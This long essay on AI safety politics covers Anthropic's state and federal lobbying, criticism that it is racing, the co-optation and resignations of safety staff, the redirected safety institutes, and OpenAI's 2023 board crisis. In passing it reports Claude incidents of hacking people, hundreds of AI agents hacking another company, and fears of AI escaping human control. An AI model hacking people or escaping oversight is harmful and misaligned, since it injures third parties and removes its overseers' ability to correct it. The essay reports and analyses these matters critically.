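Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI safety laws but that people should now judge them by their actions. On December 7, 2026, Amodei replied with a long account of his lobbying. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed the reply.

Amodei began with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety plans for the largest models. He wrote that every large AI company hated it, and he thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He therefore drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway. Samin's account is that Anthropic tried to weaken the bill, for instance by opposing enforcement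 before any harm had occurred. Both accounts can be true, since a company may ask for a weaker bill in exchange for not opposing it.

The company did better the next year with SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. Anthropic then promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believes it played a key role in the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. Supporting any such law was politically risky, and a company without large revenue would probably have had less effect.

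In Washington, however, the same influence turned much of the safety movement against Anthropic. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's proposal for licensed auditors. He thought Anthropic's bill might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) described safety advocates as "viscerally angry".

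Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the main objections in turn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied to each:

- **Overriding state law.** Cimino said Congress should do this only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft left states in charge of child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and Anthropic would revise it to give them more say over evaluators and over a developer's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz answered that the federal standard on offer was not very strong.
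- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, with an independent evaluator's assessment behind it. Cimino compared this to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said the standard of proof should guard against abuse without being too high to use. Mowshowitz thought the government must be able to block first and argue afterwards, since some AI disasters would be irreversible. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.
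- **Risk thresholds.** The draft copied the level of harm that triggers its rules from California law. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider this. Mowshowitz considered the California level a compromise from a time when industry was politically stronger.

In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The draft looked like a complete bill, although congressional offices had only asked to see Anthropic's ideas in legislative language, and its clause overriding state law was too broad. He had not read the draft because the company was not seriously trying to pass it. He wrote that for a real bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

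His explanation makes a deliberate plot to weaken regulation less likely. It also means that the safety-minded chief executive of one of the world's most powerful companies never checked text that the company gave to lawmakers. The argument for founding a company depends on the founders' values guiding how it uses its influence, and in this case they evidently did not guide the draft closely. The post drew about 1.9 million views. Members of the public raised a different objection, with one asking why the head of a private AI company was designing American law.

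### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

On October 19, after Cimino's statement, Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the criticism. He listed nine things the company had done in the past year that made him ask what it really was. Two days later, Amodei replied publicly. He thanked Calvin and called harsh criticism of companies like Anthropic healthy for a free society.

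| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for slower development |
| It signed deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| The third Responsible Scaling Policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
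| The weaker compliance framework does not bind internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, blamed incidents of Claude hacking people on "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals | Could have been handled better |
| Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after companies reached an accord on superintelligence at the White House | Could have been handled better |
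| The draft bill would override parts of state law and make it hard to block a model | Could have been handled better |

Both men accept that Anthropic handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill badly. Amodei seems to think some such errors are normal for a company acting under pressure. He doesn't deny the chip team, the deals or the revised policies, but he doesn't regard them as failings.

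He answered with his own list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Some concerned policy: its work on SB 53, its support for export controls, and its proposals in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Others limited what it sold or to whom, such as the biological safeguards, the Mythos delay, and its refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. He also cited the clash with the US Department of War, the company's detailed public reports on its models, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In his view, these "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

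Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial and did not think any were cynical. But he thought other legitimate considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

Even if every item is accurate, the two lists don't settle the dispute, because they are evidence about different things. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up money for safety, while Calvin's shows the company building the means to move faster and reserving the right not to stop. Biological filters make it harder for a criminal to misuse Claude, but they do little to prevent Claude from helping to build a successor nobody can control. Someone who worries mainly about misuse will therefore find Amodei's list more persuasive than someone who worries mainly about loss of control will.

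### Is it a race to the top or just a race?

Judging by Anthropic's conduct, CA23 thinks the company is following a different strategy from the one it describes. CA23 wrote on November 29, 2026, that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use up its lead doing alignment research, and let AI systems improve themselves until it can gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to secure the future.

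CA23 nonetheless makes six points in Anthropic's favor. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic has one of the few complete plans for it. If the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, that plan may be the best. People today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power. Its models show less ordinary misbehavior than OpenAI's. Its commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and it has probably improved competitors' practices.

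The points about policy and competitors support the race to the top as Amodei describes it. The point about human morality is a strange argument for a company, since any group that wants power could use it. The advantage that depends on misalignment risk being negligible is of little use to a company founded on the fear that it isn't. CA23's first objection to the plan is that Anthropic won't have much of a lead to use up.

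In an essay published the next day, Amodei denied that he is rushing to build safe AI first, but stating his intent can't refute a conclusion drawn from what Anthropic does. That evidence is mixed. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which counts against the charge that it is going as fast as it can, but $500 billion of computing power and the use of Claude to develop its successors support the charge.

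### The break of November 2026

For most of its history, Anthropic regarded AI safety researchers and policy experts as allies, but some of the most prominent turned against it as it prepared to sell shares. The joint statement organized by the Center for AI Safety appeared the day before the listing. The next day, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI by themselves. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, spoke to the crowd.

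Steven Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". So8res accused the company of communicating evasively. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in an interview whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei brought up Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticizing Anthropic, a claim Coxon rejected almost immediately.

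Some people have doubts about Anthropic but have not rejected it. Ivan Vendrov worked there three years before writing *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) and remembers a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him. He compared the company's outlook to that of the Los Alamos physicists after the first atomic test, who concluded that they had to get serious because everyone might die.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered by restating the race to the top and said that the company remained true to its vision. Amodei gave a more concrete answer on November 30. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it had also put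 off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The revised Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required such unilateral delays, so Anthropic chose them freely and can end them whenever it likes.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei called this a small first step and an experiment. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought 85 was closer. He assumed that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level, in which case the waiting periods would add a total of 12 weeks.

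Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. OpenAI, the rival that matters most, did echo the call for guardrails, but endorsing guardrails is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

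## What happens to safety-minded people who join companies and agencies

The invented example of founding an AI company included a 30% chance that the founders' judgment would drift. Nobody knows the real figure for people who take jobs at AI companies and government agencies, but sociologists have long studied one way this drift happens, called co-optation. An institution takes in its critics and changes them more than they change it.

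The American sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency founded in 1933 that built dams and sold electricity in a poor part of the South. To win over suspicious local elites, it let the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby run much of its farm program. The colleges stopped being a threat, but they pulled the agency toward the interests of better-off farmers and got it to buy less land for public use around its reservoirs. Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an institution gives up real power to outsiders strong enough to hurt it.

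The TVA organized ordinary farmers, by contrast, into local associations that helped carry out its program but had little say in it. In this formal co-optation, outsiders share the work and the public responsibility but not the power. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's ideas, credits Selznick's book with leading scholars to study political struggles between interest groups inside organizations. His account of the TVA itself is open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis, attributes more of the agency's early development to New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination".

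Few people can do AI safety research, so a company that wants to hire them may have to give them some real influence, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did with the land-grant colleges. Or it may give them a title and a page on its website but no real influence.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work. Leaders listen more to people who might leave than to people who never would. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organization then loses the critics it most needs.

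Hirschman was struck by how rarely officials who opposed the Vietnam War resigned in protest. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former White House staffer, he described how the government turned some of them into official dissenters. Colleagues expected them to object at every meeting and could discount the objection in advance. The bombing continued, while the dissenters felt they had done their duty by objecting.

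AI company employees have spoken out in large numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. Addressing the government rather than their employers made the petition easier to sign, but also weaker evidence of what the signers would do if their own company were the only one that could slow down.

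### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can become less worried without anyone changing their mind. People who find the work unacceptable don't apply, and some who come to find it unacceptable leave. If this were the main cause, individual employees' views would stay the same for years while the average shifted.

One piece of testimony suggests that years at a company don't wear down people's fears about AI. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Seniority is an imperfect measure of how years at a company affect people, though, because many of Anthropic's earliest employees were already worried about catastrophe when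 they arrived.

### Pay and equity

By 2024, experienced AI researchers had reportedly received pay packages as high as $10 million (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Employees usually receive much of their pay in shares, so a researcher who persuades the company to delay a model may lose money. If equity distorted people's judgment, they would tend to resign soon after their shares vested (became theirs to keep), and they would find expensive safety measures less convincing as their holdings grew.

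Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, although employees have to stay six months before any stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but its value would probably fall if people acted on his warnings. His resignation shows that he was sincere, but not how most employees respond to the money, because he had less to give up than a colleague with several years of stock.

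Employees who plan to donate their equity still have a conflict of interest. One Anthropic employee has said that the company matches donations of stock, three to one on up to half of an early employee's equity and one to one on up to a quarter for people who joined later. An employee who plans to give everything away may therefore want a high share price as much as one who plans to spend the money, and feel less uneasy about it.

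### Confidentiality and exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the agreements.

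Before then, outsiders could reasonably have assumed that someone who left OpenAI quietly was content. The non-disparagement agreements made that inference worthless, because satisfied and frightened former employees would both have kept silent. Anthropic had also once used secret non-disparagement agreements, according to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company the following year. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) called this bad and thought that a public comment on the company's behalf had given a misleading picture, which has since been clarified. Anthropic has discontinued the agreements and no longer enforces the old ones.

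Companies still protect ordinary trade secrets, and outsiders they let in must keep them too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, a right OpenAI's former employees lacked under their agreements. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

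### Colleagues

People who work together on something frightening can talk one another into it without meaning to. An Anthropic employee who holds equity said that it had very little effect on their thinking and that other pressures were stronger: a social circle made up of colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. The list is believable, but it is hard for people to judge which of their own motives is strongest.

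A sign of this kind of pressure would be assumptions that nearly everyone inside shares but equally informed outsiders don't. Coxon gave a possible example when he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Exaggerated fear of rivals would do a lot of damage at a safety-minded company, because its argument for building AI at all depends on how bad the rivals are.

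### Superalignment and the narrowing of jobs

A company can keep its safety staff but give them little power to act. The signs would be that the team doesn't get the resources it was promised, studies problems chosen to suit the product schedule, or can comment on a launch but not delay it.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case. OpenAI announced it in July 2023 under co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. That would have become a much smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

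Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it was formed. Lazzaro cited a colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who reported that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. Leike wrote that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team had a public mandate, two eminent leaders and a publicly known figure for the computing power it was promised, but no way to make OpenAI hand over the chips. OpenAI didn't have to change Leike's mind about the risks, because it could keep employing him without providing the chips for as long as he was willing to stay. When he left, he joined Anthropic within the month to do almost the same work. Lazzaro took this as a sign that a company's record on safety was starting to matter in the competition for researchers. That would give companies a reason to treat their safety staff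 well. A good record also gives a company an advantage in hiring everyone else, including the people who make its models more capable.

### Insiders as proof of good faith

An employer can use safety-minded people to reassure others without taking their advice. The TVA did something close to this with the farmers' associations. A company doing it would point to its safety team whenever critics complained, but would not change its plans when the team warned it.

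Insiders cannot easily avoid promoting their company. They vouch for it when they praise it, and they may still be advertising it when they warn that its technology might kill everyone. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that skeptics see such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon felt it necessary to write that his own fears were not a "marketing stunt".

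### Leaving Anthropic, and staying

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his job was to make models more capable, not to research safety. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to Nolan, he thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

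Coxon's charge was narrower than many headlines implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

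Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, kept his job after replying in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

This exchange is hard to reconcile with a simple story of co-optation. Hubinger was saying alarming things about his employer's product while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. His years there had not made him less afraid or less willing to say so. He and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working despite it. Hirschman's account of the Vietnam officials suggests a less comfortable reading, that a company can tolerate an employee who says it may help to kill everyone as long as the employee keeps working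 there.

Leaving Anthropic gave Coxon a larger audience than most insiders ever get, though he won't have it for long and no longer sees what happens inside the company. His post had more than 115 million views when Axios published its interview with him. On October 5, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify that day, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies, before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills.

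Not everyone who leaves does so in protest. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. He had planned to explain the move later, but wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation had prompted him to say more at once. He did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct, but he thought competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He also thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of AI agents hacked another company.

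Benton moved to METR to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. He doubts that voters and politicians will support slowing AI down while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening in them. His knowledge of how a frontier company works presumably makes him more useful there. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger took this route to influence, which has limits. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show how much a company can still keep outsiders from seeing.

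Benton also vouched for his former colleagues. He wrote that Hubinger, who had been his manager, meant what he said and had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in them. Many safety researchers Benton knows feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

### The redirected institutes

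People who join a government agency face a different risk, because elected politicians can change its purpose. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models, and both hired researchers worried about catastrophe. By mid-2025, both governments had renamed their institutes.

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and this was largely true for people worried about losing control of AI. In July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

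The American institute changed more. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The next month Wired reported that the government had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for what he called demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

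Limiting the work to demonstrable risks matters a good deal to AI safety advocates. A government can show today that a model helps with hacking, but not yet that a future model would escape human control. Advocates want to prevent such an escape before anyone can demonstrate the risk.

Neither government had to win over its researchers to redirect their work. Lutnick could change the institute's instructions without persuading its researchers that bias mattered more than extinction. The skills and testing programs survived, and they would be useful to a later government with different priorities. In the meantime, a researcher who had taken the job to prevent a catastrophe had to decide whether testing models for hacking skills was close enough to that goal.

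### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith has explained his move into a frontier company more fully than most people who have made one. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, where he wrote about AI seeking power and scheming against its makers. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best way he could help, but he wasn't confident.

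He first questioned whether the job of improving such a document would help much, since most of the danger probably comes from AI that disobeys it. He gave this doubt some weight but thought the work was worth trying anyway.

His next worry was that Anthropic does more harm than good. He guessed that it does more good, because a frontier company can do useful things that others can't, such as studying dangerous behavior in the newest models and credibly sharing the evidence. He also felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. In a footnote he admitted that this comparison could mislead, since it also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic acting well even when doing so would severely damage its business. He did not think the question was decisive, because a person can do good work inside a harmful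 institution.

Some advocates think safety-minded people should work on capability restraint, and do so from outside the companies they want to restrain. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important. But the purpose of slowing down is usually to gain time for safety research, so somebody has to do that research. He added that insiders can help with restraint too, for instance by supporting regulation.

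He had less to say against the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and that this encourages groupthink and makes others reluctant to criticize the company. He called this a real concern and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

He had negotiated how freely he could speak. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write about anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated. He knew that social pressure and lack of time could still keep him quiet, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

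He also expected the job to affect what he believed. He had published his main views before joining and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. When a reader asked why he would accept equity, he replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that the money was too much to turn down casually. He said he might donate some of it, and that he also cared about his own freedom and security and about helping his family. He would take the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more.

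Finally, his joining might lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, and he wrote the post partly to prevent that. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in it. He did not think any private company should be able to put everyone alive at such risk, and he supported efforts to stop companies from doing so. He thought the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

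One reader said that this read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. His position is consistent, because someone can think that a law should forbid an activity and also that, while no such law exists, it is better to have careful people doing it. But it obliges him to actively support the law. Carlsmith said that he supported the right kind of global restraint and hoped to help bring it about, although it was not the focus of his work. Several employees of frontier companies had signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but he had not, because he wanted to think through its condition about public support.

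### Telling co-optation from an honest change of mind

A person who joins a company and comes to view it more favorably may have given in to pressure or learned something. Carlsmith declined to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. He was right to, because he joined partly to see things he could not see from outside.

A record made before joining helps because the person cannot later revise it to match their new beliefs. Carlsmith's post is a good example. His condition about public writing is specific enough that he could notice if Anthropic broke it, but he was vaguer about the company's larger choices. A reader asked under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race. Without some answer, it will be hard for Carlsmith or anyone else to say that the time to drop out has passed.

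Someone who is learning honestly should sometimes change their mind in ways that are inconvenient for their employer. If every new fact makes the company look better and the case for leaving look weaker, something other than the facts is probably influencing their views.

One can also ask people who have seen the same things and have no stake in the answer. Evaluators with employee-like access come closest, but what they see may not settle the question. METR found that much of the redacted evidence in its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together, so two honest people could see all of it and still disagree.

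Asking insiders how dangerous they think AI is will not reveal much about how money and friendship have influenced them. Hubinger, Benton and Coxon would give similar answers, though one stayed, one left to inspect the companies and one left the industry. Money and friendship more directly influence people's views on what to do about the danger. Employees would reveal more by writing down, before they have much equity, which decisions by their company would make them resign. An employee who stays after such a decision might still be right to stay, but should be able to give a reason that persuades people who own no shares.

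## Board seats and the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive

Board seats appeal to AI safety advocates because an AI company's board of directors can fire the chief executive, whom a safety researcher at the company can only warn. A director needs a majority to dismiss anyone, but even one in the minority can question executives, ask for documents and hear about plans before the public does.

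OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, did not work for shareholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it set up a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about the powers of such a board in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. He said that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers without managing the nonprofit themselves, and that they may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's lawyers attacked his ignorance of AI rather than his account of a board's powers.

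OpenAI's independent directors also held no shares in it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Part-time directors know little about a company beyond what its executives tell them, so a chief executive who misleads them can take away much of their control without breaking any voting rule.

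### The $30 million seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky then ran, announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this wider partnership. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on what the money would pay for.

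Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few companies would do the most advanced AI research and that safety work would depend on them. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two that mattered most. It thought a funder close to one of them could encourage alignment research inside the company, make the subject more respectable outside it, and learn how the field worked. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organizations that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

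Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two of its advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties helped him learn what was happening at OpenAI but made it harder for others to treat his judgment of the company as independent.

The sharpest criticism at the time came from *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), which noted that the grant was only about 3% of the billion dollars that donors had pledged to OpenAI. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, which Hoffman thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. People deciding a year later where to put their money or their careers would see that the main funder of AI safety supported OpenAI and conclude that OpenAI was good for safety. If the money did matter, Hoffman still objected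 to the grant, because it would enlarge an organization that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

Commenters replied that OpenAI had little need of an endorsement because it already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted. One added that pledged money is not yet in hand, and that OpenAI might have found $30 million more useful than it looked. Supporters of the grant have since argued that without it OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner, which seems likely given the pledges. What Open Philanthropy got for its money is harder to establish. It had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. According to one secondhand account it had, but a non-disclosure agreement kept people who knew the details from sharing them.

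When Musk left the board in early 2018, Karnofsky was one of the four directors whom OpenAI listed. He stepped down in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and now studied AI policy at Georgetown University, joined the board that year. Several other directors left in 2023, and by that autumn the board had six members. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the seats. The independent directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

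### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever started the effort to remove Altman. He later testified that he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year but hadn't considered it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In 2023 he took his concerns to Toner. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He didn't tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

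On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had voted for it. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no example. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as an executive, but he quit within hours, Fortune (2023) reported. Three senior researchers also left that day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), including Aleksander Madry, who led a team that assessed risks from AI.

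Over the weekend Murati worked to bring Altman back. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". According to Sutskever, the board also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He said he was very unhappy about the idea but the other directors were more supportive, and that it soon failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

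By Monday Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had fired Altman three days earlier, also signed.

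On November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board and promised an independent review. Altman rejoined the board only after that review, in March 2024, along with three new directors who had experience running large organizations.

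### What the directors later said

Toner gave her account in stages. In December 2023 she said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She also said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the 2026 trial she described no single cause, but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied being dishonest.

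McCauley gave similar testimony, listing resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, confirmed part of Toner's story, testifying that the board was extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason to treat her evidence with some caution.

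Murati gave the most damaging evidence. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

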